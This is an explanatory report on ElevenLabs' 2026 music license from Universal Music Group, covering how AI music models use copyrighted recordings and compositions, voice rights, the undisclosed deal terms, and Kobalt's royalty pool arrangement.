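# ElevenLabs' license from Universal Music Group and the market for licensed AI music

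## What does an AI music company need permission for?

ElevenLabs builds AI models for speech and other audio. On September 10, 2026, it announced a multi-year agreement to license music from Universal Music Group (UMG), the world's largest record company. ElevenLabs called the agreement its first with a major label. The first planned product is a platform, still unnamed and in development, where fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of songs by participating artists. Since late 2025, record companies have signed several such deals with companies whose software generates music, including some they had previously sued.

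The value of a deal like this depends on what an AI music company needs permission for, which varies with the product. A company whose software writes new songs from a typed description does most of its copying while it builds the software, out of public view. A company that offers remixes also gives customers altered versions of existing songs, and it may imitate a real singer's voice.

### How a music generator works

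A digital recording is a long list of numbers, tens of thousands for each second of sound. Most developers compress that list before doing anything else with it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an open system from 2023. Its compressor cuts each second of audio into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes, called tokens, each chosen from a table of 2,048 entries. This reduces a second of music from 32,000 numbers to 200 tokens, so a 30-second clip becomes 6,000 tokens. A decoder can turn the tokens back into sound, with some loss of detail.

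The developer then trains a model on the compressed recordings. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes training as a repeated process in which the developer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the expected result, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring it closer. MusicGen learns to predict the next tokens in a piece of music. Other systems learn to turn random noise into music by removing the noise step by step.

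Once the model works, a user types a request, such as "a slow country ballad with steel guitar." Another piece of software converts the words into numbers that guide the model, the model produces a new sequence, and the decoder turns that sequence into audio. Some systems can also start from lyrics, a melody or an existing recording, and a remix tool must be able to start from a recording.

Developers copy recordings at nearly every stage of building an AI music model. They download the recordings, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and save filtered subsets. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that these steps clearly involve the copyright owner's right to control reproduction. Training creates more temporary copies as the computer loads works in batches. The reproduction right still applies if developers delete the files afterwards.

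It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Office that one image model cannot contain all the pictures it was trained on, because its weights take up 4 gigabytes and the pictures about 80,000. The Office accepted that training on a work does not by itself make the weights a copy of it. But it reasoned that if a model can produce a near-duplicate of a work that the user's request did not supply, the work must be in the weights in some form. A Munich court addressed the same issue in July 2026, in a ruling that covered training copies, memorization and outputs. It found that two versions of the song generator Suno infringed six compositions. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the judgment is not final.

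Outsiders can seldom check what a company copied. Modrzejewski and colleagues compiled comparison tables with 105 entries, 43 of which list the source of the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. This doesn't prove unlawful copying, but it means that musicians often have only a company's statement about its data to rely on.

### The two copyrights in a song

A song on a streaming service usually carries two copyrights. The composition is the music and any lyrics, and its authors are the composer and the lyricist. The recording is a particular performance of the composition, and its authors are the performers, the record producer, or both. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, warns that neither copyright is a substitute for the other. When a second singer covers a song, they make a new recording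 of the same composition.

The people who make music often do not keep these rights. Performers typically sign recordings over to a record label, and songwriters typically assign compositions to a music publisher, or hire one to manage them, in return for a share of the income. Some well-known artists own their recordings, but an AI company that wants a large catalog will mostly deal with labels and publishers.

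Universal, Sony Music and Warner Music Group (WMG) dominate the business and are known as the major labels, or majors. Each belongs to a group that also owns a large publisher, so one group can sometimes license both copyrights. There are also thousands of independent labels, too many for a start-up to approach one at a time. Merlin, a membership organization, negotiates with digital services on behalf of many independent labels and distributors, so a service can license their recordings through a single deal.

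A license from one company covers only what that company controls. Universal cannot license a Sony recording. It also cannot license every composition on its own records, because an artist on a Universal label may sing a song whose writer is with Sony's publishing company. Manatt reported in *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* that Universal's October 2025 license to the music generator Udio covered both recorded music and publishing. It is worth checking whether any AI music deal covers both.

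### Why new songs raise mainly the question of training

A training license is permission to copy music in order to build a model. It is the main permission at issue for a generator of new songs, because US law gives the owner of a recording little control over music that merely sounds like it. Under the U.S. Code's *17 USC 114*, the owner controls new versions that rearrange, remix or alter the actual sounds on the recording. The right does not cover a separate recording made up entirely of other sounds, even one that imitates the original. Congress intended this limit, and lawmakers wrote in a committee note, carried by the reference site CustomsMobile, that "mere imitation of a recorded performance would not constitute a copyright infringement", however exact the imitation.

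So a label that objects to large amounts of AI-generated pop has its clearest claim against the copying done to train the model. On June 24, 2024, the three major labels sued Suno and Udio, whose software turns text requests into finished songs, for training on their recordings without permission. The labels have since settled some of those suits by granting licenses, starting with Universal's settlement with Udio in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio*, 2025).

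Manatt pointed out in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that the labels sued only over recordings, not over compositions or singers' voices. The labels cited generated tracks that closely resembled "Johnny B. Goode" and "All I Want for Christmas Is You" only as evidence that the companies must have copied the originals. But outputs can also infringe in their own right. If a generator returns a recognizable melody or set of lyrics, the publisher may have a claim even if no label does.

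Suno and Udio defended their copying as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a license. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Much of the argument concerns the first factor, particularly whether the new use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. The labels had already argued against this defense in their complaints, saying that the companies copied purely for commercial gain and that their product would displace human music. Suno's chief executive responded that its technology produces completely new outputs and does not memorize and repeat existing music.

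The Copyright Office leaned toward the labels, but its report is only advice. The Office wrote that training on works to make content for the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative", and gave the example of an audio model trained on sound recordings. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, highlighted this passage in *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office’s Report on Generative AI Training*. The Office also stressed that fair use depends on the facts, including how a developer got the works and what limits it puts on outputs. Whether fair use covers the training of music models remains in dispute.

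Losing that dispute could be very expensive. A US copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of how much money it lost. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, these range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. For 10,000 works, the total would be between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. There may be fewer works than tracks, because the statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work. The labels asked for the maximum in 2024, and the ABA Journal wrote that the total could run to billions of dollars.

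### What a remix adds

A remix service also needs an output license, which lets users make and use new versions of existing songs. Fair use is a weaker defense here, since the argument that training is lawful when the results are new is little help to a company whose customers ask for versions of existing songs.

Suppose a fan wants a country version of a pop hit, sung in the original artist's voice. Universal controls the recording, and the song has two writers, one with Universal's publishing company and one with Sony's. The service would need the following permissions.

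| What the service does | What it uses | Who can usually give permission |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model that will rework the song | Every recording and composition in the training data | The labels and publishers that control them (training license) |
| Keeps parts of the original track, such as the vocal, and changes the rest | The actual sounds of the recording | Universal, as the label (output license) |
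| Gives the fan a new arrangement of the tune and words | The composition | Both publishers, Universal's and Sony's (output license) |
| Generates new singing that sounds like the artist | The artist's voice | The artist, unless a contract has passed that right to someone else |
| Lets the fan share or download the result | The recording and composition again, and the voice if the track imitates it | The same parties, who may allow listening only inside the service |

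Many of the commercial arguments are about the last row, because labels often want a "walled garden", a service whose AI-made tracks users cannot download or release elsewhere.

Whose permission the service needs depends partly on how it makes the track. If it lifts the singer's vocal from the original and puts a fiddle and steel guitar behind it, it is altering the recording's actual sounds and clearly needs Universal's permission. If the model sings the whole song afresh in an imitated voice, the track may contain none of those sounds. A company could then argue that the limit on the recording copyright protects it, much as it protects a human impressionist. Universal would probably answer that a track is hardly independent of the recording if the model learned the voice from it. A license that covers both methods avoids that dispute. The publishers have a claim either way, since the tune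 and words are the same.

Human musicians need less permission to cover a song. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 50*, once a song has been released on a recording, others may make their own recordings of it if they pay the composition's owner under a compulsory license, which the owner cannot refuse. A country band could therefore cover the hit without Universal's permission to use the recording. It is far from clear that this rule would help a service that generates altered versions on request, and the license gives no rights in the original recording or in anyone's voice.

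Permission to use a voice is the least settled item on the list. Copyright does not protect a voice, for the reason Congress gave about imitation. Protection in the United States comes mainly from the right of publicity, a set of rules, varying by state, that let people control commercial uses of their identity. A bill called the NO FAKES Act would add a federal right. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. The bill would make companies and individuals liable for producing or distributing a digital replica of someone's voice without that person's consent. It would also let people license their voices, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, and would extend the protection to families after a death, according to the Office of Representative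 María Salazar, one of its sponsors. Two earlier versions failed to pass. The issue affects ElevenLabs because its announcement with Universal promises "personalized vocal experiences" alongside remixes.

### Who gets to refuse

A label that controls a recording may be able to license it without asking the performer, depending on their contract. Under an opt-in rule, an AI music company uses an artist's or songwriter's work only if that person agrees. Neither copyright guarantees this to a performer who has signed the rights away, so opt-in generally has to come from a contract or the label's own policy. In June 2026, groups representing artists, songwriters and managers published a joint letter against "default participation" in AI uses, which Modrzejewski and colleagues cite as a record of those groups' position. ElevenLabs and Universal say their platform will use music from "participating"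 artists and songwriters, and The Next Web, in *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal*, took this to mean artists who choose to take part.

"Opt-in" can still describe very different arrangements. An opt-in rule might apply to remixes but not to training, or the other way round. A singer might welcome country versions of a song but object to an imitation of their voice, and the law firm Manatt advises artists to settle creative controls of this kind before they agree. The firm also expects people who share rights in a recording to disagree sometimes about its use. In the example above, if the artist agreed but the writer at Sony's publishing company refused, the service could not offer the song to the fan.

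## What did Universal and ElevenLabs agree in September 2026?

Universal and ElevenLabs have not published their contract. The public knows about it from a short joint announcement on both companies' websites and from press coverage that adds little. Music Week's *UMG and ElevenLabs to launch AI-powered music platform* noted that the deal followed reports of licensing talks over the past year.

The companies announced that Universal will license music to ElevenLabs for several years and that the two will jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters. ElevenLabs will also launch a platform where fans can rework songs by participating artists. The agreement provides for more products and "fan experiences" later, which the companies did not describe.

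Almost all the detail concerns the fan platform. ElevenLabs and Universal gave no example of a tool for musicians, so it could be anything from software that repairs a demo recording to a way of releasing a song in several languages. The two companies will develop the musicians' tools together, but ElevenLabs will launch the fan platform. ElevenLabs will probably also hold the customers' accounts, collect their money and pay the rights holders, as the operator of a service normally does.

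The license seems to cover the copyrights in both the recording and the composition of a song, though the companies did not say so explicitly. They promised music from participating "artists and songwriters", and songwriters would have little to participate in if Universal had licensed only recordings. The companies did not explain how they will handle songs co-written by someone with another publisher.

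### What fans could do to a song

The announcement lists remixes, mashups, "new track interpretations" and "personalized vocal experiences", without defining any of them.

A remix normally keeps part of a recording and changes the rest. Software can split a finished track into layers, such as vocals, drums and bass, or a label can supply the layers from the original sessions. A fan could then keep the singer's recorded vocal from a slow ballad, speed it up and use the model to replace the piano with a dance beat.

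A mashup combines two or more songs, typically by laying the vocal from one over the backing track of another. The software has to bring both to the same tempo and a compatible key, and the service needs the rights to both recordings and both compositions. Both artists would have to participate, and a singer who is happy to be remixed might still object to being paired with a particular song.

A new interpretation is probably closest to a cover version. The tune and words would stay recognizable while the style changed, for example from pop to bossa nova. The companies did not say whether the model would reuse the original vocal or generate everything from scratch.

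"Personalized vocal experiences" is the vaguest of the four. It could mean an imitation of the artist's voice singing a fan's name in a birthday version of a hit, which would require the artist's permission to imitate their voice. It could also mean the fan's own voice replacing the singer's or joining it in a duet. A duet might not require that permission if the service used only the singing already on the record.

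ElevenLabs already does something similar with speech. The actor Matthew McConaughey, an investor in the company, uses its technology to produce a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter in his own voice, as Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* reported. But in November 2025 ElevenLabs settled a lawsuit by two voice actors, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, who alleged that it had cloned their voices without their consent to make default voices on its platform.

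Universal's chief executive, Sir Lucian Grainge, told staff in an October 2025 memo that the company would not license AI models that use an artist's voice without the artist's consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. If Universal keeps to that policy, fans will be able to use imitations only of singers who have agreed to it. The September announcement does not repeat the promise in those terms. It refers to participation in general, so it is unclear whether an artist who joins for the sake of remixes is also agreeing to voice imitation.

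### Why the platform is separate from ElevenLabs' other music products

The announcement limits the deal considerably by describing the new platform as "distinct and offered separately from" the music products that ElevenLabs already sells. It names two of these products, ElevenMusic and the Music API. ElevenMusic is a consumer app for generating and editing original songs. The Music API lets other companies' software generate audio with ElevenLabs' music models, and is used by media companies, social networks and makers of music software.

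The announcement does not add Universal's songs to ElevenMusic or the Music API. A paying ElevenMusic user has not gained the right to remix a Universal hit, and an advertising agency cannot use the Music API to order a new version of one. Unlike ElevenMusic, which makes new songs, the planned platform will alter existing ones.

Eleven Music, with a space, is the model that ElevenLabs launched in August 2025, and ElevenMusic is the app that followed in April 2026. Gizmodo's *The Record Labels Are Done Fighting AI. Now They Want a Cut* reported that the planned platform would be separate from "Eleven Music", which it described as a music generator similar to Suno's. The announcement names the app and the API as the products the platform will be separate from, which leaves open whether it will run on the same underlying model as they do.

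A remix tool needs a recording as input each time a fan uses it, but its model doesn't have to be trained on that recording. ElevenLabs could run Universal's tracks through a model it trained on other music, in which case an output license might be enough. Or it could train a model on Universal's catalog, which would also require a training license. The announcement's phrase "built on licensed music" fits either design.

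If ElevenLabs does train on Universal's recordings, it would have a commercial reason to use the improved model in its other products too. The contract may forbid this, but services that are separate for customers could still share a model, and the companies made no public statement about whether these would. Suno was more specific about the models it released the day before. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, confirmed that their training data contained no recordings from Universal or Sony, Music Business Worldwide reported.

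### What the companies did not disclose

The announcement leaves out most of what an artist, a competitor or an investor would want to know.

| Subject | What the companies said | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Multi-year" | The number of years and any right to renew |
| Payments to Universal | Nothing | Any advance, minimum payment or shares in ElevenLabs |
| Payments to artists and songwriters | They will be "fairly compensated" | The royalty formula and how the two groups split the money |
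| Exclusivity | Nothing | Whether either company promised not to sign similar deals |
| Price to fans | Nothing | Whether fans will subscribe, pay per track or use it free |
| Downloads and sharing | Nothing | Whether tracks can leave the platform, and who owns them |
| Training | The platform will be "built on licensed music" | Whether Universal's recordings may train ElevenLabs' general models |
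| Opt-in | Artists and songwriters will be "participating" | How they join, what they agree to and whether they can leave |
| Countries | Nothing | Where the license applies and where the service will open |
| Name and launch date | "Now in development" | Both |

Universal almost certainly did not promise ElevenLabs exclusive rights to AI remixes, because it had already announced a license in May 2026 for a Spotify tool that lets fans make covers and remixes. Grainge also described ElevenLabs as an addition to a "growing ecosystem of partners." ElevenLabs could instead have agreed not to offer a competing service with another label's music, but there is no evidence of that.

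Part of the payment could conceivably be in ElevenLabs shares, since Universal has taken a stake in one AI company, Stability AI, alongside Sony and Warner. The payment could also include an advance, an up-front sum that later royalties are usually set against. ElevenLabs had raised $500 million in February 2026, so it could have afforded one. The terms may eventually become public. ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that month that the company was working toward a stock market listing, and companies that list in the United States must disclose contracts that are important enough to their business.

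It is unclear whether fans will be able to download their remixes. If they can listen only inside the platform, the remixes will not compete with ordinary releases on Spotify or Apple Music. If they can export them, Universal will need a way to track the copies and collect money for them elsewhere. Staniszewski credited Universal with "rights management expertise", which would be useful in either case, since even a two-song mashup could mean owing money to two performers and half a dozen writers.

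The announcement doesn't use the word "opt-in", but Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* and The Next Web both took "participating" to mean Universal artists who want to take part. Grainge had called opt-in protections "critical" at a trade event in Los Angeles on May 21, hours after Universal announced its Spotify deal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on AI, Spotify*. Universal is unlikely to have dropped the idea four months later.

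The terms of the artists' opt-in are much less clear. Artists might choose song by song or have to offer their whole catalog. Someone would also have to choose on behalf of artists who have died, and decide what happens to fans' existing remixes when an artist leaves.

### What the two chief executives said it was for

Grainge said of the deal that responsible AI could help people discover music, deepen their engagement with artists and "unlock new revenue opportunities for the creative community." Staniszewski talked more about the product, saying that AI opened up new ways of "interacting with our favorite music and artists." He said ElevenLabs would supply the models, while Universal would contribute its community and its knowledge of rights.

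Both men spoke of benefits to artists and songwriters, but neither said what his own company would earn. Nor did they offer evidence that fans want to remix songs or would pay to do it. Such omissions are normal in a press release, but they leave readers with little idea of how large a business the companies expect.

Grainge later said more about AI when he spoke to investors after Universal's third-quarter results. Schlinger (2026), in *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren*, reported his estimate that streaming services now receive more than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in early 2025. Grainge said that on some large services, AI acts had up to five of the top ten albums in the blues charts, without clear labels. He called for licensed innovation, transparency and fair economic terms, and did not want his remarks taken as an argument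 against AI. He also said that unethically made AI tracks should never earn money on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand.

These remarks help explain why Universal would campaign against AI music while selling licenses for it. Engadget had pointed out that tension in September, noting that a few months earlier Universal had joined other major labels in calling for low-quality AI tracks to be banned from charts worldwide. Grainge distinguishes between AI music made with permission and payment and AI music made without them. His position is coherent, and it is also convenient for Universal because the company sells that permission.

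### How the press received it

Several reports made the platform sound more advanced than it was. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026), published by Semafor the day after the announcement, suggested in its headline that the service was already open, but it was still in development. Music Week's headline accurately said the companies planned "to launch" it. Angelo also described such licenses both as a way to turn lawsuit targets into customers and as a bet that letting fans play with the technology may make it less mysterious to them.

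Gizmodo was the most critical. It complained that there were few details, not even a name, and argued that the labels were now looking for ways to profit from AI at their artists' expense, with the artists' work turned into "training data and modifiable material." It compared the moment to the start of music streaming, when, in its telling, the labels handed their catalogs to Spotify and let it become a giant. It suggested that this time the labels were trying to exploit the catalogs themselves. The article ended by sarcastically asking whether all these artists were going to get rich.

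Some of this criticism goes beyond the known facts. The companies have not said that Universal's recordings will be used to train AI models, and songs by artists who decline to participate should not appear on the platform. Gizmodo also called Universal one of the last holdouts among the labels, but Universal had been granting licenses to AI companies since its settlement with Udio in October 2025.

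The complaint about money is harder to dismiss. Universal and ElevenLabs promised fair compensation without saying what they consider fair, and artists who have signed away their recordings depend on the label to negotiate it. Participation may not be entirely voluntary either, since a new artist could find it awkward to refuse a platform their label is promoting. There is no public information about how Universal will ask artists to take part.

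### Where things stood in December 2026

The platform does not appear to have opened. On November 10, two months after the announcement, ElevenLabs still had the words "Now in development" on its website. That is weak evidence on its own, because companies rarely update old press releases. But by early December there was no sign that either company had announced a name, launch date, price or participating artist. There were also no reports of an ElevenLabs license from Sony or Warner, so Universal is its only known major-label partner.

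## How did a voice company come to license music?

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022 to make artificial speech that sounds human. The company added music three years later, when Staniszewski said business customers and ordinary users had been asking for it. Its customers include makers of advertisements, audiobooks and games, who can be sued for using a song without permission, so licensed music was easier to sell to them. ElevenLabs reached deals with independent music companies more than a year before it reached one with Universal.

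### A business built on speech

ElevenLabs' customers use its models to narrate audiobooks, translate advertisements into other languages and run AI agents for sales teams and call centers, according to *ElevenLabs IPO preparations could start in 2028, says its CEO* (Dina, 2026). These agents are software that holds spoken conversations, for example to arrange a refund or book a medical appointment. By the end of September 2026 they were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, according to ElevenLabs (2026). They were the company's fastest-growing product, and enterprise customers brought in 55% of its revenue.

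ElevenLabs also pays people for the use of their voices, and had paid creators more than $11 million through its voice library by April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. In November 2025 it opened a separate Iconic Marketplace for famous voices, which offers Michael Caine's voice and, through their estates, those of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing. Companies must ask the person or estate for approval to use a voice. ElevenLabs could handle imitations of singers on the planned platform similarly, although neither it nor Universal has said that it will.

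Investors have repeatedly raised ElevenLabs' valuation. In February 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026). In September, investors bought $300 million of shares from employees at a $22 billion valuation. Two months later the company was in early talks to raise money at $33 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (2026).

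Sales have grown quickly too. Companies like ElevenLabs usually report annual recurring revenue, which projects their current subscriptions and contracts over a full year. ElevenLabs' was $350 million at the end of 2025 and passed $500 million by May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*. The company reported $600 million in September, and one person told Bloomberg in November that it had reached $700 million. Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs made a $116 million profit in 2025, which is unusual for a young AI company.

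Staniszewski said in November that the company could start preparing for a stock market listing in 2028, and The Information's *ElevenLabs Hires CFO, Eyes 2028 IPO* reported that it had hired a finance chief with that year in mind. If only a listing would make the Universal contract public, it will probably stay private until at least then.

### How much of the revenue comes from music

ElevenLabs does not appear to have published its music revenue, and no outside estimate has been found. Enterprise customers account for 55% of the company's revenue, but that share doesn't show how much comes from music, because some of those customers may be buying music as well as speech.

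The share is hard to work out because of how ElevenLabs sells music. When Eleven Music launched, ElevenLabs offered it through seven plans, from Free to Enterprise, most of which share names with the company's general subscription plans. A single subscription therefore probably pays for both voices and music. Even ElevenLabs might have trouble deciding how much of a video producer's monthly fee to count as music revenue.

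ElevenLabs prices its consumer app, ElevenMusic, separately. Users can make seven songs a day free or pay $9.99 a month for up to 500 tracks, as PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* reported. At that price, about 58,000 people would have to subscribe for a full year to bring in $7 million, or 1% of the recurring revenue reported in November. ElevenLabs has not said how many subscribers the app has.

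Music is probably still a small part of ElevenLabs' business, given how much of its growth comes from agents. If so, the company could lose money on a remix service for years, or close it, without endangering the rest of its business, unlike Suno and Udio, which sell little besides music. Universal has a partner that can afford to pay but may not need the product to succeed.

### Eleven Music started as background music

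ElevenLabs was already planning music features in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Bertelsmann, the German media group that owns the music company BMG. It launched Eleven Music on August 5, 2025, and advertised the tracks customers made with it as cleared for broad commercial use.

ElevenLabs trained the first version of its music model on production music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. Composers write production music for films, advertisements and videos, and customers license it from a library. Often one company controls both the recording and the composition, so an AI developer can get all the permission it needs from that company. Production music also suited the product because many of the first customers wanted this kind of music.

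Some of the training music probably came from SourceAudio, which licenses music for film, television and advertising. ElevenLabs had signed an agreement that gave it access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. It also had a deal with Landr, which offers music production and distribution tools.

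On launch day ElevenLabs announced two more licenses, with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and Kobalt, a large independent music publisher. ElevenLabs intended their music for a second model, Eleven Music Pro, which it planned to release "in the coming months."

By December 2026, ElevenLabs did not appear to have released a model under that name. The $9.99 Pro subscription is a price plan, not a model. ElevenLabs described the model behind its April 2026 app as fully licensed. It may have trained that model on the Merlin and Kobalt music and dropped the old name, but it doesn't appear to have said so. Kobalt's terms tied songwriters' pay to the use of their songs in training, so the writers may have earned nothing under those terms if ElevenLabs never trained a model on their songs.

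### What users could not ask for

ElevenLabs' rules for Eleven Music prohibited requests that named an artist, songwriter, song, album, label or publisher. A customer could ask for "a slow country ballad with steel guitar" but could not name a singer. The rules also barred users from entering a distinctive portion of a song's lyrics, or asking for an imitation of a recording artist's voice that could mislead people or suggest an endorsement.

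Kobalt told its songwriters about further safeguards in an email that Billboard obtained. The model's output was not to contain song titles, lyrics, the names of artists or music companies, or identifiable soundalikes. The ban on lyrics presumably covered only existing lyrics, since the model could write songs with words. ElevenLabs was to watermark and fingerprint the output to monitor its use, and an outside company acceptable to both sides was to detect and block copyrighted material.

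The rules also barred customers on the Free, Starter and Enterprise plans from putting their music on streaming services, while customers on the four other plans could release at least some of theirs. "Commercial use" therefore varied by plan, and a business might be able to use a generated track in an advertisement but not release it on Spotify.

These rules would make the planned platform with Universal impossible, because a fan who wants a bossa nova version of a hit has to identify the song, and listeners are supposed to recognize it. ElevenLabs therefore has a practical reason to keep the products separate, whatever the contracts require.

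### ElevenMusic brought in fans and remixes

ElevenLabs had moved toward remixes before it signed with Universal. In January 2026 it released an album made with AI that featured Art Garfunkel, Liza Minnelli and other artists. It put a standalone ElevenMusic app on Apple's App Store on April 1, and at the end of that month it launched the full service, which combined streaming, new songs and remixes. More than 4,000 artists, most of them independent or little known, had music on the service.

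An ElevenMusic user can choose one of these artists' tracks and change its genre or tempo, or turn it into something less recognizable. ElevenLabs released a second album with the service, eight tracks for users to remix. Its executive producer, Roahn Hylton, said real artists wrote the songs and real singers performed them.

The service invited fans to listen to songs and rework them. Billboard called this a significant shift in customer, because eight months earlier, in August 2025, Kobalt had told its writers by email that the model would help power a library of production music for studios, brands and creators. The email listed background music, novelty songs and material for social media as likely uses.

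Kobalt's writers had therefore agreed to license music for one kind of product, and ElevenLabs had started selling another. It is unclear whether their license covers the newer service, or whether ElevenLabs uses the same formula to pay for it. PYMNTS reported that royalties depend on listener engagement and the platform's revenue, but ElevenLabs has not disclosed the calculation. An artist who lets fans remix a track might reasonably expect payment each time someone uses it, which is different from payment for training.

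Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists, confirmed a license with ElevenLabs on April 30. The same day, it announced that it would block AI tracks from unlicensed platforms, though by September it was working with Suno. The license added to ElevenLabs' catalog of independent music, but the companies do not appear to have published its terms.

ElevenMusic gave ElevenLabs several months of experience with a remix service before the Universal announcement, but the service lacked famous songs. Remixing is probably more appealing when people already know the original, and a license from Universal could supply familiar songs. Staniszewski had said in August 2025 that he would love to work with all three major labels, though he avoided a question about whether he was negotiating with them.

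### The terms Kobalt negotiated

The public knows more about Kobalt's license than about any of ElevenLabs' other music deals, mostly because journalists obtained the messages that Kobalt sent to its clients. The license is worldwide and lasts two years, so it will expire in August 2027 if it began when the companies announced it. Songwriters have to opt in before ElevenLabs can train on their work, and Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, described the arrangement to them as a pilot.

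Even after an opt-in, a song was eligible only if Kobalt controlled all of the composition's mechanical rights, which cover its reproduction in recordings, and Merlin had cleared the matching recording. This ruled out songs with a writer at another publisher and recordings on Universal, Sony and Warner labels. Kobalt says it represents, on average, more than 35% of the top 100 songs and albums in the United States and Britain. Many of those were probably ineligible, since hits often have several writers and a major-label release.

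ElevenLabs would set aside a royalty pool for the writers who took part. Each writer's share would depend first on how many of their works ElevenLabs used to train the model, compared with everyone else's. ElevenLabs would then adjust that share using "digital proxies", which a source described to Billboard as measures of the songs' popularity on other online services. The source did not name the measures.

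Compositions and recordings would each receive about half of the royalties. Music Business Worldwide contrasted this with streaming, where publishing gets about 25% and recordings about 75%. Publishers in the United States often blame their smaller share on the compulsory license, which also lets a band record a cover without asking permission. No such rule applies to AI training, so publishers can refuse to license their songs and use that power to ask for a larger share.

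Kobalt also obtained a most favored nation clause, which automatically improves its terms if another party negotiates better ones. Less is known about Merlin's agreement, but a source told Billboard that its safeguards and payments were similar to Kobalt's, and Merlin's members also have to opt in.

### How such a pool would divide the money

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ElevenLabs earns $500,000 from a model and puts 20%, or $100,000, into the royalty pool. Half of the pool goes to the owners of recordings, which leaves $50,000 for compositions.

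Three songwriters supplied the 100 songs used for training. Ana wrote 10 well-known songs, Ben wrote 40 that are moderately popular, and Cleo wrote 50 that hardly anyone plays. A simple way to account for popularity is to score each of Ana's songs at 5, each of Ben's at 1 and each of Cleo's at 0.2. Ana then gets 50 points in total, Ben 40 and Cleo 10.

| Songwriter | Songs | Points | Payment if only the number of songs counted | Payment by points | Payment by points if compositions got 25% of the pool |
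|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 50 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cleo | 50 | 10 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

These amounts are before Kobalt's fee. The equal split doubles what every songwriter would get under a streaming-style division. For Ana and Cleo, though, the popularity scores matter more, because they change each writer's payment fivefold. A songwriter deciding whether to opt in would want to know how ElevenLabs calculates the scores, but the source would not disclose this.

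The formula does not include how customers use the model. If thousands of people generate songs in Ben's style, he earns no more unless the extra sales enlarge the pool for everyone.

New catalogs can also reduce existing payments. If another publisher added songs worth 900 points and the pool stayed the same size, Ana would have 50 points out of 1,000 instead of 50 out of 100, so her payment would fall from $25,000 to $2,500. She would be better off only if the new songs helped ElevenLabs earn more than ten times as much.

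### Could Universal's terms raise Kobalt's?

Suppose a record label persuaded ElevenLabs to pay $60,000 instead of $50,000 for the recordings in the example above. If Kobalt's clause applied, ElevenLabs would also have to pay $60,000 for the compositions, and its total bill would rise from $100,000 to $120,000. Music Business Worldwide noted that the clause might put off large record companies that want a bigger share than publishers get.

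Universal is such a company, although it also owns a large publisher and could offset losses in one business with gains in the other. If it did negotiate a better rate for its recordings, Kobalt would want to know. Whether Kobalt could claim the same rate depends on several things that ElevenLabs and its partners have not disclosed.

The clause's effect depends mainly on which products it covers. Kobalt's license was for Eleven Music, and the planned platform is separate from the products ElevenLabs already sells. If the clause covers only Eleven Music, Universal's terms for the new service probably don't affect it. If it covers any music license ElevenLabs signs, it would still apply even if the new service had a separate website and a different name. Keeping the products apart would help ElevenLabs argue that the clause doesn't apply, but there is no evidence that it did so for this reason.

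The two licenses may also pay for different things. Kobalt's pool pays for the songs included in the training data, while Universal might receive a fee each time a fan remixes a track, or a share of subscriptions. It is hard to say which is better without knowing how many people will use the platform. An advance or ElevenLabs shares would be even harder to compare with a royalty rate, so the contract would need to define what counts as a better term.

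Accounts also differ on whose deals would improve Kobalt's terms. Music Business Worldwide reported that better terms for an owner of recordings would do so. In its email, Kobalt referred to equal terms "across publishers and labels", which suggests that a better deal for Universal's publishing arm would too.

The question may matter little if Kobalt's license expires in August 2027 and the planned platform opens only shortly before then, because there may be little money in dispute. Kobalt would then have to negotiate again anyway, and it would know more about what Universal had obtained.

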